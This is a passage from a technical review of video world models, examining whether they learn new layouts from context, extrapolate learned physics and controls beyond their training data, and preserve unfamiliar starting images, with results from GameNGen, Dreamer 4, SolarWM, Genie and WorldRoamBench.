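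The main test doesn't isolate layout, because a model trained on 128 mazes has also seen only 128 combinations of textures, room heights and cameras. In a smaller test that comes closer to isolating it, Wang and colleagues recorded three walks through each of four new mazes that differed only in features such as the arrangement of the walls, then compared the states of L2World's memory. Walks through the same maze tended to produce similar states. The memory therefore holds information about the layout, but twelve walks is a small sample, and the memory could distinguish four mazes with much less information than a full map.

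### Scrambled and misleading context

If a model gets its map from the context, damaging the context should make its predictions less accurate. Wang and colleagues shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context but left the actions in place, so many actions no longer led to the right view. The model trained on 32,000 mazes lost more accuracy than the one trained on 128. They conclude that learning a new map depends on the context, while recognising an old one depends more on the weights.

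The result is in the expected direction, but the model trained on 32,000 mazes also had a larger improvement to lose. In new mazes, 10,000 steps of context had improved its predictions by 8.3 dB, compared with 4.0 dB for the other model. A stricter test would supply an intact context from the wrong environment.

*Scaling to Adapt* includes such a test for its new pairs of mechanisms, for example a rotation of the controls combined with another rule. Each nonempty context held 256 recorded moves.

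| Context | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% |
| Right rules, actions reassigned among the moves | 40.2% |
| Right rules, one move repeated | 36.8% |

The model uses the pairing of actions and outcomes in its context. When the context shows the wrong rules, the model does worse than with no context, because it follows them. Changing the layout made no difference, but every frame showed the whole grid, so the test did not require memory of where the walls were.

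These results also show that the two definitions don't cover every case. The model can't have recognised the pair of mechanisms, since no training environment had both, but it may have recognised each one and combined them. Similarly, in the mazes, a model might know every texture and type of junction from training and learn only how they connect. GameNGen's edited *Doom* levels, built from familiar walls and doors, would also fall between recognition and learning.

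### Layouts described in words

Language models can also act as world models, by predicting in words what happens after each action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to imitate ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using 40,000 recordings of another model acting in it. Seven language-model agents then attempted tasks in both ALFWorld and the imitation. Li and colleagues also replayed the agents' actions from the imitation in ALFWorld to check whether they worked.

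| Test | Success in ALFWorld | Success in the imitation | Imitation's actions replayed in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Known room types, new layouts | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| New room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

On average, the imitation matches ALFWorld nearly as closely in new rooms as in the standard tasks, but the gap is larger for some agents. In known room types with new layouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 87% of tasks in ALFWorld and 72% in the imitation, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better in the imitation. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned how actions change a room rather than memorising particular layouts.

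That seems right, but the model didn't have to discover the layout, because its prompt lists the contents of the room, including what is inside closed cupboards and drawers. The model also has to keep track only of where each object is, not of walls or routes as in a maze, because the agent goes straight to a cupboard by naming it.

In Li and colleagues' tests on TextWorld, a text adventure game, the imitation had no such list, so it had to fill in missing details and got some of them wrong. Agents won 99.9% of games inside the imitation, but when Li and colleagues replayed the agents' actions in the real game, only 91.6% succeeded. Agents playing the real game directly won 99.5%.

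A written description can also give a model new rules. The world model in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) reads a short manual for a grid game, which describes, for example, which character is the enemy and how it moves. In several settings, agents trained in this model played unseen games better than agents trained by other methods.

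Exploring an unknown layout is much harder for language models than reading about one. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested several models on small mazes that they could see only in part. The models failed to build a representation of the maze, and an agent that could use its message history as working memory still didn't solve small mazes reliably.

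### From mazes to photorealistic video

To test L2World in richer scenes, Wang and colleagues used ProcTHOR, a simulator of furnished houses. They trained the model on 5,000 recordings from these houses and tested it in new ones after 1,000 steps of context. It scored 19.7 dB without earlier training on mazes, 20.9 dB when it started from the version trained on 128 mazes, and 21.9 dB when it started from the version trained on 32,000. Some of what the model learns in mazes about using its context therefore carries over to places that look quite different.

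Adding recordings of houses helped L2World more than training on mazes did. With 40,000 house recordings and no maze training, it reached 24.9 dB. But its score fell to 23.0 dB after 10,000 steps of context, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the recordings, at 2,000 frames each, were too short to teach it to use such a long context.

Photorealistic video makes environment learning harder in two ways. The limit for learning rises with the number of possible states and observations, and Wang and colleagues kept their mazes free of meaningful objects to hold that number down. Real footage also rarely stays in one place for long. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorizon* that only 3.8% of the 30-second windows in their training video contained a genuine return to an earlier view. Such clips do little to train a model to learn a layout, however many places they show.

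Broad training data may still help by making a close match more likely. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites GenAD, a driving model trained on more than 2,000 hours of video from around the world, which also works on driving datasets it never trained on. This could be because its training data contains closer matches to the new streets, so the result doesn't show that the model learns new streets from context.

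*Memorizon* found signs of both learning and matching in a video model with 5 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues measured whether the model draws a place the same way on a second visit, with and without access to earlier frames of that place. Access to the frames raised the correlation between the two visits from 0.18 to 0.36 on web photographs, and from 0.31 to 0.50 in new rendered scenes. The improvement was smallest in scenes from the training data, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the model having learned those places and partly redrawing them from its weights. Replacing the frames with frames from another episode cut the correlation by 83%, so the model does use them. However, the correlation only measures consistency between visits, so a model that drew the same wrong room twice could still score well.

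The biggest obstacle to applying the maze results to rollouts from a starting image is that Wang and colleagues filled the context with real frames. In such a rollout, only the first frame is real, and the model predicts the rest. When they replaced single real frames in the context with L2World's predictions, later predictions got worse, and the decline was largest when the inserted prediction was least accurate.

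A longer context can even reduce consistency under these conditions. When Liao and colleagues widened their model's window from two chunks of video to ten, without selecting frames by place, average consistency on the web photographs fell from 0.18 to 0.13, with declines for 16 of the 20 photographs. They explain that each generated chunk drifts slightly from the photograph, and a wider window keeps feeding that drift back to the model.

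## Do learned rules of motion and control carry over to new conditions?

A model that keeps a new scene's layout may still change what is in it according to patterns in its training data. Oasis did this even in ordinary *Minecraft* scenes. When Hafner and colleagues had a person build inside the larger version of Oasis, the model soon added big structures that the player hadn't built, perhaps because players in the training recordings usually keep building once they start. The player could complete 5 of 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4.

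### Balls faster than any in the training data

The best-known test of learned motion uses much simpler scenes. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024; published at ICML 2025) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of coloured balls. In each video, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball falls in a curve. The models receive no actions as input, because the first three frames determine everything that follows.

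In training, the balls had a radius between 0.7 and 1.5 and a speed between 1 and 4, in the simulator's units. The tests outside these ranges used smaller and larger balls, speeds of 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6, or both. The error is the average difference between a ball's true speed and its speed in the generated video. Measuring the real videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010, so no model can be expected to do better.

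For constant motion within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million. Outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427, and increasing the model size or the amount of training data did not steadily reduce the error. A 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

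More videos from the same speed range cover that range more densely, but none of them shows a faster ball, so the training loss still doesn't constrain how the model behaves at higher speeds.

Pretraining on internet video didn't help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained video generator, on the same task. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it. Its tokenizer reconstructed the out-of-range videos almost perfectly, with an error of 0.011, so the failure came from the learned dynamics. But this result covers only one pretrained model and one way of fine-tuning it, and Kang and colleagues suspect that plain moving balls are too unlike internet video for the pretraining to help.

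An average error doesn't show how the models handled balls moving at unfamiliar speeds. If a model replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest training speed, its error would average 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones, assuming evenly spread test speeds. The reported average of 0.427 isn't directly comparable with these figures because it also includes balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size. *PhysWeep* (2026) describes a method that could test for this behaviour. It prompts a video generator with a series of physical values, measures the value each video shows, and fits two rules to the results from outside the familiar range. Under one rule the output stops at the edge of that range, and under the other it moves back to a default value.

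Models handled unfamiliar speeds better when those speeds fell between familiar ones, but a wide gap still caused errors. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a ball that started at a medium speed drifted towards the slow or fast range. With a narrower gap, the model usually kept the right speed. Adding some medium speeds to the training data also helped, even with the same total number of videos. In collisions, errors remained small for missing pairs of speeds surrounded by training data but became large for pairs outside it.

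### Colour before shape

Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In one test, they trained a model only on videos of fast balls, and mirrored some of the videos so that balls moved in both directions. When they gave the model a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and move left. A model trained without the mirrored videos never did this.

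They also tested which features determine the closest example. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then started it from a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue ball became a blue square right after the given frames, and the red square became a red ball. By comparing features in pairs, they found that the model prioritises colour, then size, then speed, then shape. It keeps the features early in this list and changes the later ones to fit a training example.

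The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a square into a ball alters only the corners, while changing its colour alters the whole object. Kang and colleagues tested this with a ring, where many more pixels must change to make a ball. The strict order disappeared, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The order therefore can't be assumed to hold for other images, such as a photograph of a corridor.

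The coloured shapes are a clear but extreme case of fallback. Every square in training was blue, so the data contained no evidence that colour and shape could vary separately. When sizes and speeds varied continuously, the model kept most unfamiliar pairings of size and speed.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of objects on a larger scale in PHYRE, a 2D simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations. The models trained on up to 60 of these, with 100,000 videos of each, and were tested on the other ten. Ten people judged whether each generated video looked physically possible.

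| Combinations in training | Model parameters | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

More data and a larger model both helped with new combinations, unlike in the tests with faster balls. The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, but the greater variety is the more likely reason for the improvement. Even when trained on only six combinations, the model did well on those six, so it already had enough videos.

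The six combinations the model had seen included every pair of object types, yet two thirds of the new scenes still went wrong. Typical errors were balls that vanished and rigid bars that broke and then recovered.

### Later tests with actions

These experiments used small models from 2024 that took no actions as input. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, tested models that did. They built eight simulated tasks and trained a separate diffusion model on each, using the frozen tokenizer of Wan 2.1. Given one frame and the list of actions, each model generated the rest of the video. Each task has a test set in which one property differs from the training data.

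The table shows five of the tasks. Motion error is the squared pixel error, times 1,000, counted only where the real video changes noticeably.

| Task | What changes | PSNR, familiar → new | Motion error, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes | 25.4 → 25.3 dB | 11.4 → 7.5 |
| Move a two-link arm | Target region | 35.9 → 35.7 dB | 5.6 → 8.9 |
| Push a rope | Rope length | 36.7 → 34.8 dB | 2.6 → 12.9 |
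| Move a seven-joint arm | Size of workspace | 28.4 → 21.8 dB | 13.5 → 53.8 |
| Push a cloth over a ball | Cloth size | 19.7 → 16.2 dB | 63.7 → 93.7 |

The results confirm that models often do worse outside their training data, though they don't always fail there. Performance dropped very little on average when the number of cubes being pushed was unfamiliar, although cubes occasionally disappeared. With the rope, PSNR fell by less than 2 dB while the motion error rose fivefold. PSNR can hide errors like this because most of the picture is a still background.

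Xue and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the task matters more than the type of physics. The models generalised well on tasks with few controls and simple visible geometry, but had difficulty with many joints or large deformations. That fits the table, but a longer rope and a larger workspace aren't changes of equal size, so some tasks may have had a harder test.

Another result suggests that errors can rise gradually beyond the training range. *Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows* (2026) adapted a video model to predict wind around buildings, training it on wind speeds up to 20 metres per second. Within that range, the model's error, scaled by the variation in the true flow, was between 0.52 and 0.64. Beyond it, the error rose from 0.57 at 21 metres per second to 0.71 at 27. The error was already considerable inside the range, so the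 model had less accuracy to lose. Wind around a building also tends to keep a similar pattern as it strengthens, so this may be an easy kind of extrapolation.

The 2026 survey *World Models* similarly concludes that video generators learn regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but that nothing in them enforces physical laws.

### Good directions from a bad map

A city's streets also impose rules about which turns are possible. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-style models on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each example lists the start, the destination and a series of directions such as north or east. The training data did not include a map of the 4,580 intersections.

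Vafa and colleagues trained one model on each of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

However, legal moves are weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

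A stricter test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the second model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so random mistakes alone don't explain the result.

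Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
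| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The model trained on random routes probably handled detours better because its routes were more varied, rather than because of its size or amount of data. It had the most data and was much larger than the model trained on plain shortest paths. But the model trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-route model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model did. Random routes contain many wrong turns, so they include examples of recovering from them, which are missing when every route is the best one.

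The random-route model handled detours even though its implied map was incoherent. A simulator may likewise respond well to unusual actions without representing a consistent place, so good responses alone are poor evidence that it has learned a layout.

### Orbits without gravity

A year later, the same group asked whether a model that predicts motion accurately has also learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

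They then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its outputs. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. When a reference model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

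The original model predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems very well, even without a representation of force that it could readily apply to a new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, much as Valevski and colleagues did with past frames in GameNGen.

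The length of the context then determined what the model learned. With 100 past positions, its internal features encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) but the ellipse less precisely.

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a planet of mass $m$ at position $\vec r_t$, and a short time step $\Delta t$,

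$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \frac{\vec F(\vec r_t)}{m}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The two positions give the planet's velocity, and the force gives the change in that velocity. A model that can use only these positions has to compute the force, or something equivalent, to predict well. A model with a longer history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and follow the curve.

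Fitting the ellipse gave better predictions over long stretches because it was less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore produce a model that never computes the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would cope better with situations unlike the training data. Shortening the context also has a drawback in a video world model, which needs a long history to retain information about a maze.

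### Old controls in a new part of *Minecraft*

Control over a player's movement has carried over much better. *Minecraft* has three regions: the Overworld, with forests, deserts and oceans; the Nether, with lava and red blocks; and the End, with yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4 on video from all three, but gave it the players' key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld.

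They then had the model predict 16 steps of play in the Nether and the End, given real earlier frames and the player's actions. They expressed its score $q$ as a share of what action labels could add:

$$\text{share} = \frac{q - q_{\text{no actions}}}{q_{\text{all actions}} - q_{\text{no actions}}}.$$

A share of 0% means the model did no better than one trained without action labels, and 100% means it matched one trained with action labels for all the video. Dreamer 4 reached 76% for PSNR and 80% for SSIM, a measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. So it could apply most of what it had learned about the controls in the Overworld to places where it had never seen an action label.

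It also needed few labels. In a separate test across the whole dataset, labelling 100 of the 2,541 hours of play gave 85% of the possible gain in PSNR and all of the possible gain in SSIM. Labelling ten hours gave 53% of the PSNR gain and 75% of the SSIM gain.

However, the model had already trained on video of the Nether and the End, so only the combination of familiar controls with a familiar kind of scene was new. When Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether video altogether, the model did poorly from Nether starting frames.

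The scores also don't show which actions carried over. Turning the camera changes nearly every pixel, while placing a block changes only a few, so the scores probably depend more on looking and walking than on mining or building.

### The same keys at a different speed

*MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when familiar keys have a new effect. Its benchmark contains clips from 3D scenes built in a game engine, with a record of the controls. Fifty of these clips, half in first person and half in third person, vary how far one step moves the character and turns the camera. For instance, one setting turns the camera by 0.4 degrees per step and another by 1.4.

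The name of the key doesn't reveal the setting, so the model has to infer it from earlier frames. Ye and colleagues compared two versions of their own model, MIND-World, one given real video of the scene as context and the other started from a single image. They also tested Matrix-Game 2.0, an openly available world model, from a single image. The table shows squared pixel error, where lower is better.

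| Model | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| MIND-World, single image | 0.1200 | 0.0677 |
| MIND-World, with real video as context | 0.1226 | 0.0685 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, single image | 0.1084 | 0.0777 |

The context contained the information the model needed but didn't help. Ye and colleagues conclude that context with unfamiliar settings disrupts the model's predictions. The evidence for harm is weak, because the differences are only 1 to 2%, on 25 clips for each viewpoint. Unfamiliar settings also can't be the whole explanation, because context made MIND-World follow camera turns less accurately even when the settings were the same as in training. Its rotation error rose from 0.44 to 0.55 in first person.

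It is clearer that MIND-World failed to work out the new speed from the real frames it was given as context. Its fine-tuning clips all used the same settings, so training did not require it to learn this. Its attention also covers only 25 frames, about one second of video, so the real frames soon fall outside that window during a rollout. Wang and colleagues' results with varied cart-poles suggest that training on a range of settings would help.

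The starting image or video also strongly affected how well models followed commands, as Ye and colleagues found in repeated trials. They saw Matrix-Game 2.0 stay still when told to move left. Other models may therefore not transfer as well as Dreamer 4 did.

### Why some rules carry over and others don't

These results are compatible because some tests used new combinations of parts the model had seen in training, while others used values outside the range of its training examples.

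A model can handle a new combination of familiar parts if its training data shows that the parts can vary separately. In the Overworld, the same mouse movement turns the camera in forests, deserts and oceans, so the simplest way to predict the video is to learn one effect for all of them, which also applies in the Nether. The training data with blue squares and the data with shortest taxi routes lacked this variety, and both models failed on new combinations. Adding more combinations to the training data addresses this problem, as it did in PHYRE.

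If a model is trained on speeds between 1 and 4, more examples from that range won't show it what happens at a speed of 6. Its predictions there depend on how it happens to extend what it learned. They may be accurate if the true effect changes in a simple way, but the training data doesn't test this. Collecting faster examples would help by widening the range, but the same problem would remain at speeds beyond it.

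Camera control has another advantage over physics, which comes from geometry. If the camera turns by a small angle $\theta$, or moves sideways by a distance $d$, an object near the centre of the picture shifts by about

$$\Delta x_{\text{turn}} \approx f\,\theta, \qquad \Delta x_{\text{step}} \approx f\,\frac{d}{Z},$$

where $f$ depends on the lens and $Z$ is the object's distance from the camera. A turn has the same effect in every scene, whatever the scene contains. A sideways step also requires the distance, which the model can usually estimate from the picture. To predict what happens when a robot pushes a box, the model needs the box's weight and its friction with the floor, and a picture may show neither.

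A model could therefore turn the camera correctly in an unfamiliar room and still mispredict what happens when an object is first pushed. Success at camera control is weak evidence that a model has learned physics. Nor do the failures with fast balls that Kang and colleagues report tell us much about camera control at ordinary speeds. Camera control can still fail if $\theta$ is new, as in MIND. A useful next test would train one model on many camera speeds, then compare its errors at an unseen speed within the training range with its errors at a speed outside it.

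## Do models trained on broad video keep an unfamiliar starting image?

A simulator can supply thousands of mazes or camera speeds for training. But users might upload photographs or drawings of any kind of place, and nobody can record every kind along with the controls. Many developers therefore train a video generator first on a huge range of ordinary video, which has no record of controls, and then train it to respond to controls with a much smaller set of recordings that include them.

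This recipe should help with unfamiliar images. A generator that learns to continue video sees an enormous number of different scenes, and in nearly all of them the next frame repeats most of the last one. The generator may be able to fit that data either by repeating the context or by outputting the nearest training frame, but with so many scenes, repeating the context should be much easier to learn. Broad data also leaves fewer images outside the training distribution. However, the second stage of training can overwrite what the generator learned in the first, because the recordings with controls show a narrower set of places.

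### Adding controls without the look of *Minecraft*

In *GameFactory*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained text-to-video generator of about 1 billion parameters directly on 70 hours of *Minecraft* recordings with logged keyboard and mouse input. The generator learned the controls, but it also gave other scenes the look of *Minecraft*.

Their remedy is to learn the look and the controls in separate parts of the network. Let $W$ be a matrix of weights in the original generator. They first add a small adapter, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and train only the adapter on *Minecraft* video:

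$$W' = W + BA.$$

They then freeze $W$, $B$ and $A$, and train a new module that takes the actions as input. The adapter already accounts for the blocky look, so the module can reduce the training loss mainly by learning what the keys do. Finally, they remove $BA$, leaving the original generator with the action module attached.

Yu and colleagues compared this with training everything at once. Camera error is the distance between the camera paths in the generated video and a reference video. The last column compares the model's videos with those of the original generator, using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

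| Training | Scenes | Camera error | Similarity to original generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | *Minecraft* | 0.084 | – |
| Separate steps | Other scenes | 0.100 | 0.757 |
| All at once | Other scenes | 0.113 | 0.735 |

Separate training did better on both measures, but the difference in similarity is small for a method meant to prevent a collapse. CLIP features may be too coarse to capture blocky trees, or direct training may have ruined only some scenes. The clearest evidence of the collapse is one printed example, a cherry blossom forest, which doesn't show how often the collapse happens.

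The choice of recordings mattered more for control. People playing *Minecraft* press the forward key over 100 times as often as the backward key, and a model trained on human play left the player standing still when given the backward command. Yu and colleagues instead recorded random play in which the keys were pressed about equally often. Training on these recordings cut the camera error within *Minecraft* from 0.132 to 0.084.

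One of their examples shows the first stage influencing the controls. Given a prompt for a racing game, the model turned sideways mouse movements into steering, while the keys for moving backward and sideways lost much of their effect. Yu and colleagues consider this a sensible adaptation, since racing games rarely need those moves. Hansen and Wang would call it an ignored action. Ordinary video seldom shows a car sliding sideways, so the model may have followed its training data rather than the user's command.

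GameFactory starts from a written prompt, so it has no starting image to preserve. Its results suggest that a generator can keep its range of scenes when controls are added, but they can't show whether it would keep the details of a starting image, such as the position of a particular wall.

### Surreal pictures in SolarWM

SolarWM, by Huang and colleagues, is a family of four models that start from a picture. They have 5 to 33 billion parameters and are built on existing video generators. For the second stage of training, the researchers assembled 1.43 million clips from ten datasets of real, synthetic and game footage, and kept the roughly 877,000 that passed quality filters. The user controls the model with a camera path instead of keys.

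The generator is trained in three steps. It first learns to follow camera paths, with each frame of a clip able to draw on all the others. It then learns to predict from past frames only, with real frames as its history. Finally, it trains on its own outputs, with the model from the first step as a fixed reference. All three steps use sequences of only five seconds. In the smallest model, the starting image is supplied as a noise-free encoding and excluded from the loss, so the model is trained to continue from the image but not to reproduce it.

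The image generators GPT Image 2 and Krea produced the stylised and surreal starting images, which had features such as odd combinations of materials and dramatic lighting. The smallest model generated ten-second and roughly minute-long rollouts from these images.

Huang and colleagues report that the ten-second rollouts largely kept the starting image's style, palette and main elements. They say the minute-long rollouts, which came from five scenes, also kept their main layout. Stairs, rooms and terraces that came into view were compatible with the starting image.

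The paper prints sample frames but gives no success rate, number of attempts or layout score. This is the same kind of evidence as GameNGen's edited *Doom* levels, though the pictures are far more varied. Frames sampled across a minute also can't show whether a staircase moved between them.

If the printed minutes are typical, they still rule out a fast drift towards the training data. A minute at SolarWM's 16 frames per second is 960 frames. For a scene to keep half of what makes it unusual for that long, the model can lose at most a fraction $\lambda$ per frame, where

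$$(1-\lambda)^{960} = 0.5, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.0007.$$

That is 0.07% per frame, about 70 times slower than the 5% that would erase most of a scene in a few seconds.

The starting image may not fully explain these results, however, because each run also had a fixed written description of the scene. In training, these descriptions were 60 to 150 words long and covered architecture, materials, lighting and layout. SolarWM doesn't keep the earliest frames permanently in the context, which is a common technique. Once the starting image has dropped out, the description is the only original information the model still receives, and it could keep an illustration looking like an illustration even if the layout had changed. Repeating the runs with a blank description would show how much the image contributes.

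Huang and colleagues also ran the model for an hour without interruption and found the last frames recognisable and coherent. Those runs began with real frames from the same sources as the training clips, so they show stability in familiar kinds of places. They don't show whether the result for surreal pictures holds beyond a minute.

### Genie, from sketches to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known world models that start from arbitrary pictures. In early 2024, Bruce and colleagues prompted the first Genie with hand-drawn sketches and photographs, although it had been trained only on platform games. Its context was too short to retain the starting image for long.

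Genie 2 followed in December 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) said it turned a single image into a place that a person or an AI agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Sessions lasted about 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a model that ran in real time at 24 frames per second and stayed largely consistent for several minutes. Its visual memory reached back about a minute, and in one example the trees beside a temple looked the same after going out of view and returning. The announcement presents worlds made from text prompts, so its examples show consistency over time but provide little evidence about whether the model keeps a starting image. Genie 3 became available to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 through Google's *Project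 Genie*.

Genie 4, from October 2026, accepts either a text description or an image. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, visual details can drift, and objects may not persist while out of sight. Both problems become more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene. The model also can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The page lists the session length as "around a minute", shorter than the few minutes stated for Genie 3.

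Two of the demonstrations on that page start from reference images. In one, an illustrated city street becomes a place to travel through, and in the other, a saxophonist plays on a concrete platform floating in a lake. As with SolarWM, the text contributes to the result as well as the image. The prompt for the street runs to several hundred words and specifies the same illustration style throughout, with no photographic rendering. Another prompt, for a landscape of stained glass, rules out real grass, real water and a normal sky. The prompt writers evidently wanted to prevent a drift into realism, but the prompts don't show how often that happens without such instructions.

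Google DeepMind also says that Gemini models help keep Genie 4's simulations coherent, so if an unusual scene lasts for a minute, the video model may not be the only reason.

### An outside test of Genie 3

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested Genie 3 and eleven other world models in 1,006 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Genie 3 had the best overall score in first-person view, although some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes one of the other models, Happy Oyster.

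Their memory test sends the camera out along a path and back again, then checks whether the place is still the same. Comparing matching frames from the two legs, as MIND does, is unreliable because models rarely return to exactly the same spot. Xu and colleagues instead turn each leg into a 3D cloud of points and compare the clouds. Let $P$ be the cloud from the way out and $Q$ the cloud from the way back. Retention is

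$$S_{\text{ret}} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\sigma(P)}{\delta(P \to Q)}\right),$$

where $\delta(P \to Q)$ is the average distance from a point in $P$ to the nearest point in $Q$. The numerator $\sigma(P)$ is the same distance measured between two random halves of $P$, so it gives the smallest difference that the reconstruction can detect. If the halves lie 2 centimetres apart and the two legs 4 centimetres apart, retention is 0.5. A second score swaps the clouds, to catch structures that appear only on the way back. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two, multiplied by 100.

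Genie 3's memory score was 80 in runs of up to 15 seconds, 72 in runs of up to 30 seconds and 62 in runs of up to a minute. The average over all twelve models fell further, from 65 to 41, while their average score for following commands fell only from 83 to 80. So after a minute, a model can follow commands nearly as well as at the start, even though the place it shows has changed considerably. The first-person memory test has only 103 cases, a few dozen for each length, so small differences between models mean little.

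This memory score compares the two legs of a model's own video, so a model that replaced the starting image within the first second and then kept the replacement would still score high. Twenty other cases come much closer to testing whether a model keeps the starting image. For these, Xu and colleagues took the scene from a 3D engine, ran the model for a minute, and compared its frames around chosen landmarks with the engine's true views. The table gives six models' first-person scores out of 100.

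| Model | Visual quality | Match with true views | Memory, up to 15 s | Memory, 30–60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 66 | 78 | 80 | 62 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 70 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 66 | 73 | 77 | 38 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 69 | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| SANA-WM-AR | 74 | 21 | 71 | 57 |
| SANA-WM | 71 | 4 | 71 | 61 |

The two versions of SANA-WM, a model from NVIDIA, produce the best images of the twelve models but are among the worst at matching the true scene. SANA-WM also kept its own scenes consistent about as well as Genie 3 in the longest runs, so image quality and consistency evidently don't guarantee that a scene matches the true one.

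Part of SANA-WM's low score may come from its controls, which were among the least accurate. If the camera turns too far or moves too fast, it will show the landmarks from the wrong position even if they haven't moved. But control accuracy can't explain all the differences between models. LingBot-World scored higher than Genie 3 on following commands (91 against 76) but much lower on matching the true views (38 against 78).

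The scores of Genie 3 and Lyra 2.0, another NVIDIA model, are the best numerical evidence here that models trained on broad video can keep a layout for a minute. These scores come from no more than twenty scenes, and many of those are long corridors, which are fairly ordinary settings. Xu and colleagues also excluded runs in which the camera barely moved, so the models' scores may not all cover the same cases.

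Xu and colleagues also noticed that Genie 3's camera passed through walls less often when the starting image included a hand holding a weapon or a cup than when no hand or body was visible. Telling the model in words that the viewer was human did not fully remove the difference. They suggest that the model relies partly on visual associations from its training data.

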